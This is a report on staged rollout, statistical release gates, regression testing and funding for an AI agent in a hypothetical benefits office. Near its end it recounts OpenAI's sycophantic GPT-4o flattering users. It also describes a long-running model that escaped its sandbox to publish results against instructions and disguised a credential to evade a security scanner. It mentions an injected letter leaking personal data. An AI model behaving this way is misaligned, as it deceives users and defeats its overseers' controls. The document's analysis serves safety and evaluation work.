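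In a canary release, the office gives the agent a random 3% of cases, so it can compare them fairly with the cases that officers still handle. But 300 canary cases are too few to detect small differences. If 2% of officers' cases lead to complaints, an agent that matches the officers' rate should draw about six complaints in 300 cases. If the office pauses the rollout at 11 or more, it would stop such an agent about 4% of the time, and about a third of the time it would miss an agent that doubles the complaint rate.

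### The arithmetic of gates

By the rule of three, 300 cases without a failure put an agent's failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. The bound falls to about 0.1% after 3,000 such cases and 0.01% after 30,000. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% still has about a 5% chance of completing the first 300 cases without a failure.

The same rule helps the office choose the size of the next step. After *n* clean cases, the failure rate could still be 3/*n*, so a stage with *k* times as many cases could contain about 3*k* failures. After 300 clean cases, the agent could fail about 30 people in a stage of 3,000, or about six in a stage of 600. But the office can reach 30,000 in two tenfold jumps, whereas it would need seven doublings.

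These figures assume that each stage runs to its end. If the office stops at the first failure it finds, the detection delay matters more than the size of the stage. At 3,000 cases a month and a failure rate of 1%, about seven more failures get through during a delay of one working week.

A gate that allows no failures also blocks good agents. An agent that fails in one case in 1,000 has a 74% chance of passing all 300 cases in a test. The office can be fairer by testing more cases and allowing a few failures.

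| Gate | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | Expected failures at a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures in 300 cases | 5% | 74% | 3 |
| At most 1 in 474 cases | 5% | 92% | 5 |
| At most 2 in 630 cases | 5% | 97% | 6 |

All three gates are equally likely to block a bad agent. The third rarely blocks a good one, but it exposes twice as many people to failures if the agent is bad. That trade-off may be acceptable when the failure is a badly worded letter. If a letter reveals a claimant's new address to a violent former partner, the office should stop after that single failure.

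If the gate will extend the agent's authority over repayment proposals, the office has to count clean proposals rather than clean cases. The 300 clean cases contain only about 15 proposals, so the failure rate for proposals could still be as high as 18%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 clean proposals, or about 6,000 cases.

A case also counts as clean only if somebody has checked it. At 15 minutes each, checking 30,000 cases would take one officer 7,500 hours, or more than four years of work. The office therefore cannot verify a limit of 0.01% through case reviews alone, except for the most obvious failures.

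### How much past safe operation can justify

Developers of self-driving cars have a more extreme version of this problem. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes it as circular, because only large-scale use can settle how safe a car is, but until that is settled, there isn't enough confidence to justify large-scale use.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculated how much confidence a clean record provides by itself. They assumed that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, and chose a starting belief that represents complete ignorance of that rate. If a system has run for a period *t*₀ without failure, the chance that it also gets through a further period *t* is

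*R*(*t*) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

Setting *t* equal to *t*₀ gives one half, so after a clean record, the chance of another clean stretch of the same length is 50%. Suppose the office applies this to its most serious kind of failure, such as the letter to the former partner. After 300 clean cases, the chance of a clean month of 10,000 cases is 3%. After 3,000 it is 23%, and after 30,000 it is 75%. To reach 95%, the office would need 190,000 clean cases, or 19 months at full volume.

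Testing for longer and fixing the faults it reveals brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose engineers repaired faults as they appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated time to the next failure grew 3.6 times, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Frequent faults tend to appear first, leaving the rare ones. The office can likewise expect fewer new faults per thousand cases at each later stage.

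Assuming complete ignorance is pessimistic, because engineers usually know something about a system before they use it. They also don't need to prove at the start that it will be safe for its whole lifetime. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) uses the example of a new aircraft type. About 1,000 test flights provide little evidence about the safety of the 100 million or more flights that the type may eventually make, but they may be enough to justify operating a few aircraft for the first six months. Six months of safe flights then support operating a larger fleet for the next six.

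Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, turned this idea into a method. Let *P* be the confidence, before launch, that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. If it does have one, let *q* be the chance of a mishap per case. After *n* clean cases, the chance of a further *kn* clean cases is

*R* = [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^((*k*+1)*n*)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^*n*]

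Nobody knows *q*, so the method uses the value that makes *R* smallest. This is an intermediate value, because a high *q* would probably have caused a mishap already and a very low one would probably cause none in the next *kn* cases. If *P* is 90%, *n* is 300 and *k* is 5, this value of *q* is about one mishap in 800 cases, and *R* is 94%.

The researchers use the term "confidence horizon" for the amount of future operation that meets a chosen level of confidence. The table below, taken from their results, gives the prior confidence *P* that each horizon requires.

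| Horizon, as a multiple of past safe operation | For 90% confidence in no mishap | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |

If the office had 92% prior confidence and wanted 95% confidence in no mishap, 300 clean cases would justify another 1,500. If those were clean too, the total of 1,800 would justify 9,000 more. The horizon is measured in cases, so it gets shorter in calendar time as the agent's use grows. The 1,500 cases would last five months at the pilot's pace but about three working days at full volume. In Bishop and colleagues' example of a vehicle fleet, quadrupling production after five years cut the horizon from 7.2 years to 4.5.

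Most of the confidence comes from *P*. With no prior knowledge of the system's reliability, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 17% chance of running another five times as long without failure, compared with 95% here. A small doubt about *P* can also outweigh a claim of very high reliability. Strigini (2025) considers someone who is 90% sure that a system fails once in ten million uses, but sees a 10% chance that it fails once in 100. That person should expect about one failure in 1,000 uses.

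The benefits office probably couldn't be 92% sure that its agent will never send a letter to the wrong person. Bishop and colleagues don't expect such confidence for cars on public roads either, because the cars rely on machine learning in a complicated environment. They consider it plausible for simple, well-verified safety monitors in controlled settings. The small program that stops the office's agent from ordering payments is comparable. The office could therefore extend the agent fairly quickly where such a program blocks the worst failures, but should go slowly where safety depends on the model's judgement.

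The method also works with a weaker claim, such as being 92% sure that the agent fails in fewer than one case in 10,000, but only over a short horizon. A failure rate of one in 10,000 adds about a 1% chance of failure over the next 100 cases, but a 63% chance over a full month.

### Assumptions that agents break

These calculations assume a constant failure rate, roughly independent cases, and future cases that resemble past ones. Bishop and colleagues think this is realistic for a driverless truck in a mine, but they are more doubtful about consumer cars, because manufacturers upgrade them often and traffic changes. A benefits agent is more like the cars, because when its developer replaces the model, the clean cases belong to a system that no longer exists. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises later methods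 for applying some of the old version's record to the new one, for instance by assuming that the change was an improvement, but that assumption needs testing when the change is a new language model.

Cases are often less independent than they look. If the 300 clean cases came in groups of ten that all copied the same template letter, the office has seen only about 30 different situations, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to almost 10%. Undetected failures also raise the limit. If reviewers notice only half of all failures, 300 apparently clean cases give a limit of 2% instead of 1%.

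Bishop and colleagues warn against using a summer's driving to predict safety in winter. Similarly, a pilot in the benefits office in June is weak evidence of how the agent will perform in April, when new benefit rates take effect and claimants write in about them. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) illustrates how much old evidence is worth in new conditions with a numerical example. An autonomous vehicle moves to an area with fewer dangerous situations (9% instead of 14%) and completes 200 scenarios there without failure. With no earlier record, confidence in its safety is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old area raises this to only about 89.9%, and more of them would add little. The vehicle moved to easier conditions, but a staged rollout usually takes an agent from easy cases to harder ones, so the office should expect its old record to be weaker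 evidence than the vehicle's.

Attackers are an even bigger problem for the theory. If someone posts a letter that tricks the agent into revealing personal data, the failure rate can jump overnight, even after thousands of clean cases.

Bishop and colleagues' method also doesn't allow for any failures. A single mishap destroys the confidence built up so far, which they consider reasonable early in a vehicle's life but unsuitable later, when even an acceptably safe fleet will have some accidents. The office should therefore use the method only for failures that should never happen, and judge ordinary mistakes by their rate.

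### How organisations extend agents in practice

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases, starting with clearly defined low-risk tasks, and prioritising reversibility and containing risk over efficiency. They also recommend preventing agents approved for low-risk tasks from moving on to riskier ones by themselves. The guidance doesn't specify how many cases a phase should include or what failure rate should end it, so each organisation has to set its own criteria.

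IMDA revised its framework in May 2026 after comments from more than 60 companies. The revised framework recommends gradual rollout and advises organisations to block by default any new kind of action they have no approval policy for. This would prevent some of the unplanned growth described above.

In the first phase of its rollout of coding agents, GovTech restricted users, systems and outside tools at the same time. According to Rajah & Tann, GovTech used that time to build safeguards for the wider rollout, including a safe way to connect approved tools. This order was sensible because the safeguards were ready before most users arrived. Without failure rates, though, it is unclear how much harm the stages prevented. The first users, GovTech's own employees, also probably understand software better than most civil servants.

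Stability Solutions, which builds blockchain infrastructure, deployed agents for its employees before opening one to the public. Its 26 internal agents share information across the company. Howard, its first public agent, has a separate, restricted memory, and employees check every outside message before Howard receives it. The company expects this check to become unnecessary as the agent improves, but IMDA's account includes no criterion for when to remove it. Without a criterion, the company could drop the check because employees are tired of it, and nobody could show that this was too early.

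### Objections to starting small

Small pilots tend to attract easy cases. Suppose 80% of the office's cases are simple, with a failure rate of 0.1%, and 20% are difficult, with a failure rate of 5%. The agent would fail 108 times in a full month. In a random sample of 300 cases, the agent has only a 4% chance of making no failures. But if officers choose the pilot cases and only 2% of those are difficult, the chance rises to 55%. Random assignment prevents this bias among the cases the office is willing to include. If the office leaves out difficult cases for safety, passing the gate should only allow the agent to handle more simple cases.

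Random assignment doesn't help with effects that appear only at scale. In a canary release with 300 cases, officers review about 15 repayment proposals a month instead of 500. Suppose 5% of proposals are wrong, and officers catch 80% of the errors when they have plenty of time but only half when they are busy. If the number of cases grew 33-fold, the wrong demands that officers miss would grow about 83-fold, from about one every seven months to more than 12 a month. The office can test this in advance by mixing the 15 real proposals with several hundred from closed cases, some of them deliberately wrong, so that officers face a realistic workload. Other effects of scale are harder to test in advance, such as claimants sharing tricks or other agencies starting to rely on the agent's records, which is a reason to keep later steps small too.

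Caution can also cause more mistakes than it prevents. If officers make mistakes in 3% of cases and the agent in only 1%, limiting the agent to 300 cases a month instead of 10,000 leads to 194 extra mistakes each month. If the rates are the other way round, launching at full volume causes 200 extra mistakes a month, compared with six in the small stage. The office doesn't know before launch which is true, but shadow mode can help it find out by comparing the agent's accuracy with the officers' before the agent affects anyone. An office with strong shadow-mode results can justify larger steps, at least for actions it can reverse.

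Teams also face pressure to pass gates, especially if a manager has promised savings or funding depends on passing. A team that fails can make a small change and try again. If the agent's failure rate stays at 1%, each attempt at 300 clean cases has a 5% chance of succeeding by luck, and the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 22%. To keep that combined chance near 5%, the office would have to require about 460 clean cases in each attempt. A team can also redefine failure after seeing the results, for example by deciding that a letter to an old address was the claimant's fault for reporting her move late. The office can make this harder by writing down before each stage what counts as a failure and how many attempts the team may have. Someone outside the project should judge disputed cases and see the results of every attempt, including failed ones.

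## Changing an agent that is already in use

Few versions of an agent stay in use for long, because monitoring reveals faults that the office has to repair and vendors replace their models. Any change can also break something that used to work. A good example to follow through a repair is the wage error, in which the benefits agent mistook fortnightly pay for weekly pay and the office demanded £600 too much as a result.

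### Repairing one fault

The claimant phones to dispute the demand. An officer opens the trace of her case and sees "period code 2" in the register's response but "£300 a week" in the agent's reasoning. A repair will take days, so the duty manager first removes the agent's permission to propose repayments based on a wage look-up.

The team then has to find out which part of the system is at fault. Vinay sorts failures by whether they arise in the model's reasoning, in its input, or in the tools and software around it, and warns that teams often blame the model for faults that lie elsewhere. When a tool's data format changes or two instructions conflict, the result can look like bad reasoning.

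The claimant's payslips match the register, so the data didn't cause the wrong sum. Neither did the permissions, though they let the agent propose a repayment based on a single look-up. To separate the remaining possible causes, the team reruns the case 20 times for each, changing one thing at a time. The results below are invented.

| What the team changes | Correct sums in 20 reruns |
|---|---|
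| Nothing | 3 |
| A newer model | 6 |
| A line in the instructions that explains the period codes | 17 |
| The wage look-up returns "£300 per fortnight" instead of a code | 20 |

The model can do the arithmetic once it knows the pay period, so the main cause is that the tool gives the period as an unexplained code. The difference between 17 and 20 could be chance, but fixing the tool is still better than adding an instruction. An engineer can check the tool's output for every period code, whereas a new instruction would be included in every run and might affect unrelated cases.

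Before changing anything, the team searches the stored traces for other cases with the same error. Among the 30,000 cases since 1 March, it finds 90 with period code 2. The agent misread 72 of them, and 40 of those led to excessive demands. The agent read the other 18 correctly because the claimants had written "fortnightly" in their letters, which supports the diagnosis. The team also searches for the four-weekly and monthly pay codes, which the agent could misread in the same way. Officers are more likely to notice those errors because the resulting sums would be absurd, while a doubled sum looks plausible.

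### Writing the regression test

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes capability tests, which contain tasks an agent still struggles with, from regression tests, which the agent should pass nearly every time. It recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. In its training material, Anthropic advises the team that owned an incident to write the test for it and keep that test in the suite permanently.

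The office's test needs weekly, four-weekly and monthly wages as well as fortnightly ones, because an agent that halved everyone's earnings would pass a test with only fortnightly wages. Anthropic had a similar problem with web search, where testing only whether a model searches when it should can produce one that searches for almost everything. The office's test can also check a relation between two answers. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) suggests this technique, called metamorphic testing, for systems whose output varies. Here, £300 a fortnight and £150 a week should lead to the same overpayment, however the agent words its letter.

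The office can build part of the test from the trace. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that records every model call, tool call and routing decision in a run. On replay, the software returns the recorded results for some steps and runs the others with new code. In one of the paper's incidents, a customer asked to sell about $1,000 worth of shares, and the trading tool sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The test replays the model's original request and runs the trading tool live, so it fails with the old tool and passes once the tool has a cap. If the test replayed every step, it would return the recorded bad sale even after the repair.

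The method gave the right verdict on all six incidents that Chawla and Koul tried. But they wrote the incidents, the repairs and the tests together, and they replaced the language model with a simulation that always gives the same answer. They then made 192 small alterations to the repaired tools. The tests caught 51, and none of the other 141 let the recorded unsafe action through. No test built from these recordings could have caught 110 of the alterations, because each recording contains only one input. A test made from one claimant's case would likewise not reveal a fault in handling monthly wages.

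With a real model, passing a test once is weak evidence that a repair worked. If the repaired agent still misreads one fortnightly wage in ten, it passes a single run 90% of the time but ten runs in a row only 35% of the time. The test may also be wrong. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the reference answer was "96.124991…". After researchers corrected such faults and let the model work with fewer constraints, it scored 95%. Someone should read the trace of a failed test before changing the agent to pass it.

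### Releasing the repair

The engineer changes the wage look-up, and the new version passes the regression suite. The office then tries it in a canary release. Only about 30 of the 10,000 monthly cases involve fortnightly pay, so a canary of 300 cases will contain about one of them. The canary can reveal side effects, but it provides almost no evidence of whether the repair works.

Officers therefore also check every fortnightly case that arrives over the next month, before any demand goes out. If all 30 are correct, the failure rate for such cases is probably below 10%. That limit is still fairly high, so the team may want to continue the checks for longer. The office also has to write to the 40 claimants and refund those who have already paid too much, because the new version will not reopen old cases.

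### Why a change weakens earlier evidence

Under the terms the office set in March, its pre-launch test result expired when the engineer changed the tool. Much of the old evidence is still useful, and the office can tell which part from the traces. If the agent uses the wage look-up in 3,000 of its 10,000 cases a month, it receives the same text as before in the other 7,000, so the repair should not change its behavior there. The exception is when the agent saves a note to its memory after a wage look-up, because that note can influence a later case. But a new line in the standing instructions enters all 10,000 runs, and nobody can predict which ones it will affect.

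A small change to an agent's instructions can lower its performance, and tests before release may miss the drop. In April 2026, Anthropic instructed its coding agent, Claude Code, to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, because its newest model was too verbose. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. After users complained, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time, ran a broader set of tests, and found that the change had lowered the score on one of them by 3%. They reversed it four days after its release.

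A change can also improve an agent's average performance while making it worse on a particular group of problems. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) examined a coding agent on a standard set of software problems before and after four changes, and grouped the problems so that the old version behaved consistently within each group.

| Change | Problems solved before | Problems solved after | Groups that got worse |
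|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model from the same family | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| Model from a different family | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| New wording of the rules for submitting work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| New format for issuing commands | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Performance on some of these groups may have worsened by chance, because a group could contain as few as five problems and any rise in failures counted as worse. The pattern still matters for an office with small groups of vulnerable claimants. Suppose an update cuts the benefits agent's overall failure rate from 2% to 1.5% but raises the rate from 2% to 10% among the 200 claimants a month who need large print. Total monthly failures would fall from 200 to 150, while failures in the large-print group would rise from 4 to 20.

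### How much to retest

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed suite of tests, covering important cases and past failures, that runs automatically whenever the model, the instructions or the document collection changes. The tests check for new rule violations, such as a leaked personal detail, and ignore differences in wording. How much more the office should do depends on which of the agent's runs the change can affect and how bad a failure there would be.

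| Change | Runs it can affect | Reasonable retest |
|---|---|---|
| The wage look-up gives the pay period in words | The 3,000 a month that use it | Every period code, the incident tests and a random sample of wage cases |
| One new line in the instructions | All 10,000 | The whole suite, several runs per case, then a canary release |
| New benefit rates | Every case with an award | Sums that officers have worked out independently at the new rates |
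| A new permission | Cases in which the agent might use it | A new rollout stage, starting in shadow mode |
| A new model | All 10,000 | The whole suite, shadow mode, a canary release and recalibrated graders and alarms |

Repeated runs make the larger retests expensive. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) calculates that detecting a ten-point drop in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the drop. For 50 scenarios, that is 5,000 runs, which would cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 per run. About 100 runs per scenario is right if the old version's success rate is 90% and the office knows that rate exactly. If the office has to measure both versions, it needs more than 200 runs of each per scenario.

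The price per run may be far lower. Bhardwaj's own 7,605 trials cost $227, or about three cents each. He also found that a sequential test reduced the number of runs by 78%, though he was evaluating his own tool on only three scenarios. His most useful suggestion for an office is to add a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail. One failure in ten runs is inconclusive, and a gate should then require more runs rather than treat the result as a pass.

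An office that can't retest a changed agent on every problem can start with the groups of problems where performance is most likely to have dropped. Muse and colleagues run a few representative problems from each group on the new version, look for changes in how the agent works, and use these changes to rank the groups. Their ranking found the groups where performance had dropped sooner than a random order did, but they didn't compare it with any other method and tested it only on software repair.

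### A statistic for behavioural change

It helps to know how many cases a new version treats differently, even before anyone judges which treatment is right. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple measure:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *x* is a case sampled from those the system receives in use, and *g*ₜ(*x*) is the type of outcome version *t* produces for it, such as answering, declining to answer or passing the case to a person. *D* is the probability that version *t* + 1 produces a different type of outcome for the same case.

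Suppose the office runs the old and new versions of its agent on the same 200 cases and sorts the outcomes into three types.

| Old version | New version closes the case | New version refers it to an officer | New version proposes a repayment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes the case | 150 | 4 | 2 | 156 |
| Refers it to an officer | 6 | 24 | 0 | 30 |
| Proposes a repayment | 1 | 1 | 12 | 14 |
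| Total | 157 | 29 | 14 | 200 |

The versions differ in 4 + 2 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 14 cases, so *D* is 14/200, or 7%. A dashboard with only the totals would not have shown these differences, because the totals barely change. Both versions propose 14 repayments, but two of the new version's are against people whose cases the old version would have closed. An officer can read the 14 differing cases in an afternoon.

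If the 200 cases are a random sample, about 700 of the 10,000 monthly cases would end differently, plausibly between roughly 400 and 1,100. An estimate of *D* from the regression set, which Abbas and colleagues suggest using, can't be scaled up to the whole workload in this way because the set deliberately contains many past failures and hard cases. It can still be used to identify cases to inspect.

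Abbas and colleagues point out that *D* doesn't show whether a change is for the better, and that it misses changes in content when the type of outcome stays the same. In the wage repair, for example, the old version proposes a repayment of £1,200 and the new one £600, so the case adds nothing to *D* even though the repair has worked. *D* also gives the same weight to a needless referral as to a wrongful demand, and it doesn't take into account how the agent reached its outcome.

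Randomness also inflates *D*. If an agent chooses its usual outcome 98% of the time and a particular alternative otherwise, two runs of the same version will differ in about 4% of cases. The office should therefore run the old version twice and compare the 7% with the difference between those runs. The paper is conceptual and reports no measurements of *D* on a real system. It recommends using *D* alongside correctness checks, on both a permanent set of cases and a fresh set that reflects new conditions.

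### When the vendor changes the model

If the office rents its agent's model from a vendor, the vendor may change the model without asking or even telling the office. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Much of the drop came from extra formatting that the newer version put around its code. A person could easily delete the formatting, but software that ran the output directly would have failed.

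Freezing the model version works only until the vendor retires it, and it doesn't protect the office from changes elsewhere in the product. The shorter replies in Claude Code were one of three changes that made it worse in March and April 2026, none of which changed the model itself. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the product faster, then reversed this on 7 April after complaints. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour, which made the agent forgetful. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of tests. Engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause, and they fixed the bug on 10 April.

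The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general decline, and at first Anthropic could hardly distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. A customer would have had even less information. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions, and to gradually release any change that might reduce quality.

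Chishti and colleagues argue that deployers should test updates against their own requirements instead of relying on the vendor's release notes. Their proposal has three parts:

- A production contract is a set of measurable rules for the model's behaviour. Despite the name, it is a technical specification and not an agreement with the vendor.
- A risk-based test suite groups the tests by what could go wrong, and scores each group separately so that a good average can't hide a bad group.
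- A compatibility gate compares the scores with the contract and holds back the update for review if any group falls short.

In their example, a coding assistant has to pass more than 95% of tests on database code, format all of its structured output correctly, and commit no security violations. The benefits office might require its agent to give the correct sum in 98% of repayment cases, never send a letter to an address that differs from the one in the register, and send a large-print letter to everyone who needs one.

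The researchers tried out only the tests from their proposal. They gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models through the public website, ran each prompt three to five times, and checked part of the output by hand. Code for databases and logins stayed fairly stable across models, while structured output varied more. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, wrote JavaScript where the prompt required Python. With that model, one database function passed every test one day and failed one the next, which the researchers take as a sign of an unannounced update. With so few runs, ordinary randomness could explain the change equally well.

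They call this an exploratory validation and admit that they set their thresholds by intuition. The trial involved no agent in real use and no gate that held back an update, so it offers no evidence that the system reduces harm. Small test suites also can't confirm that an agent meets a strict threshold. If each of 25 cases passes once, the true failure rate could still be as high as 11%.

A gate also works only if the office can refuse the update. When the vendor changes a hosted model without notice, the new version starts handling claims before the office has tested it. The office can shorten this untested period by running a few dozen fixed cases every night and comparing the results with those of previous nights. If the results shift, it can withdraw permissions from the agent or send cases to officers while it investigates.

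### OpenAI withdraws a flattering model

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Separate tests can miss such a problem because they don't cover combinations of changes, and even three changes can be combined in four ways.

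The new model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a comparison liked it. But none of the tests required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed their unease.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night to limit the damage. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. OpenAI then added tests for flattery to its release process and committed to a policy that behaviour problems could block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some future models before release.

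The detection delay was short for a product of that size, and the rollback worked. But almost everyone received the update within two days instead of in small steps, so limiting the harm depended on a fast response. OpenAI's account includes no estimate of how many people acted on the model's bad advice.

### OpenAI pauses a long-running model

The second case began in 2026 with a much smaller release, when OpenAI gave some employees access to a model that can work on a problem alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests, designed for shorter tasks, had not revealed. Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a technical restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

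In one task, the model was supposed to train a small language model in as few steps as possible and post its results only on an internal channel. The public benchmark's instructions asked for a submission on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sealed-off environment, then published the result. In another task, it disguised an access credential so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it. Checking each action separately can miss the outcome that a series of actions is leading to.

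OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that the model became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained the model to retain them. It also built a monitor that follows a whole run, pauses it if the model seems to be evading a restriction, and asks the user whether to continue. OpenAI tested these safeguards by recreating some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. They caught considerably more misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited internal access, and reported in July that it had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since.

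This is a fuller repair cycle than the one for GPT-4o, because the failures led to new tests and safeguards before access resumed. The evidence that it worked is thinner than the description suggests, because OpenAI gives no number of runs or catch rate, and the monitor can't flag evasions it doesn't detect. Some readers might also dispute the severity ratings, since one of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if it hadn't timed out. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but the pause couldn't undo everything, because other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

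### Tuning the agent to the monitor

OpenAI tested its new safeguards on a small set of known incidents, the same kind of material it had used to build its new tests. This is a sensible first check, but it can't show how well the safeguards handle an evasion nobody has seen yet. Similarly, when a team keeps changing an agent until it passes its tests and stops triggering alarms, the agent may not serve its purpose any better.

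This can happen without intent to cheat. Suppose an engineer tries 20 versions of the instructions on the same 200 cases and keeps the best. If all 20 have a true success rate of 90% and their errors are unrelated, the chosen version will score about 94% on average. The extra four points are luck and will disappear when the agent handles new claimants.

A more serious problem arises when the agent learns what its evaluators like. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes this sycophancy as exploiting the quirks of human evaluators instead of giving better answers. OpenAI said in its first statement on the problem in GPT-4o, reproduced in the post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its community forum, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

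The benefits office could make the same mistake if it tuned its agent to reduce the number of proposals that officers reject. The agent might calculate more carefully, but it might also write more confident explanations or stop proposing repayments in difficult cases. Any of these changes would lower the rejection rate, and the alarm based on that rate would not go off.

The usual remedy is a held-out set of cases that the developers never see and never use to choose between versions. The office could give the engineers 36 of the 72 cases in which the agent misread fortnightly pay, and keep the other 36 for someone outside the project to run once the repair is ready. It could also hold back all the cases with four-weekly pay, to test whether the repair has removed the general fault or only the error with fortnightly pay. Every result the developers learn reveals something about the held-out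 set, so the office should use the set rarely and replace part of it each month with recent cases.

New cases are not enough if the measure itself is wrong. OpenAI's comparison involved people using the finished model, but it recorded whether they liked the answers. The ratings used in training had rewarded nearly the same thing, so the flattering model did well. The office needs at least one measure that plays no part in tuning the agent, such as the officers' independent calculations for the monthly random sample. If the rejection rate falls from 5% to 2% while these calculations show as many wrong demands as before, the agent has become better at getting officers to approve wrong demands.

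## Funding that follows evidence from use

Reviewing random cases, rehearsing a stop and repairing the wage look-up all cost money after launch. But governments usually decide before launch how much a project may spend. A department estimates the project's costs and benefits in a business case, which the finance ministry or a senior official approves or rejects.

### Why a fixed business case suits agents badly

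Suppose the benefits office asks for £10m to build its agent and run it for five years. In its business case, the office has to state how many hours of officers' work the agent will save in the fourth year. That number depends on a model that no vendor has released yet, and on whether officers will still have to check every letter or only one in 50. The office can't know either until the agent has been in use for some time.

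The guess is harder because agencies budget far in advance. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), US agencies start work on a budget a year and a half before the financial year begins. An agency that wants money for the year starting in October 2028 therefore has to describe its agent in about April 2027, and may still be spending that money in September 2029.

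Officials reported a similar problem in the UK government's *Performance Review of Digital Spend* (2025). They said the detail required at the start can be prohibitive for generative AI projects, because the benefits are too speculative to support with evidence.

A fixed business case also tends to cover building a service and leave out later work. The Review found that business cases don't always include running costs, and that departments often cut this money during the year when they need quick savings. In Public Digital's *Turning the Treasury* (2025), a consultant who used to work for the Government Digital Service (GDS) says that teams that run out of money have to repeat the whole approval process to pay for maintenance. If this happened to the benefits office in the third year, the agent might keep sending letters while the office applied for money to check them.

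Accounting rules add to the problem. The UK budgets separately for capital, which covers lasting assets such as newly built software, and resource spending, which covers day-to-day costs such as salaries and subscriptions. Most of the cost of monitoring an agent is resource spending, because it goes on reviewers' hours and model usage fees. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026), as summarised by the website Beyond the Vote, puts the resource share of digital spending at 43–46% and recommends raising it to 75%. The technology department expects its resource budget to rise as services move from development into use, according to Biometric Update's *UK boosts digital transformation spending with increased DSIT funding*.

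Many finance directors and project leaders told the UK government's reviewers that the fixed business case suits large programmes. It makes a department state what it will deliver, so a minister can hold it to that commitment. The Treasury's rules already allow departments to fund digital work in steps, but few do, and much of the paperwork comes from departments' own internal checks. New funding models won't help much if departments apply the same checks to them.

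### How much evidence the Review had

The Review's evidence consists of 18 survey responses, workshops with 35 people, and interviews with 15 senior officials and six outsiders. That is at most 74 people. The workshop participants came from 12 organisations, or 11 if GDS, which is listed twice, is counted once.

Nearly all of them spend digital money, approve it or advise those who do. They can reliably say how long a business case takes, but they can't show that another method would produce better services. The Review lists no claimants or members of parliament among its participants, and it reports most findings as what "many" or "some" people said, without numbers. Another survey offers some support. *The Scaling State*, published by the think tank Re:State in October 2026, cites a 2025 government review in which only one in five respondents thought the funding model allowed effective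 investment in digital services and in running them.

### The funding models, step by step

The first model is staged funding for innovative technologies. Applied to the benefits agent, it would work as follows:

1. The office submits a short request with a rough estimate of the benefits, which it presents as a hypothesis.
2. The funder releases enough money for a trial.
3. The team demonstrates its progress at regular showcases.
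4. If the agent is moving towards the agreed outcomes, the funder pays for the next stage. Otherwise it stops the project and gives the money to another one.

The UK government's *Government to take a ‘test and learn’ approach with spending on AI* describes a funding model in which projects are to go through larger and larger tests as long as early trials show they could save money and improve services. It names GOV.UK Chat, an experimental chatbot, as the success this model builds on.

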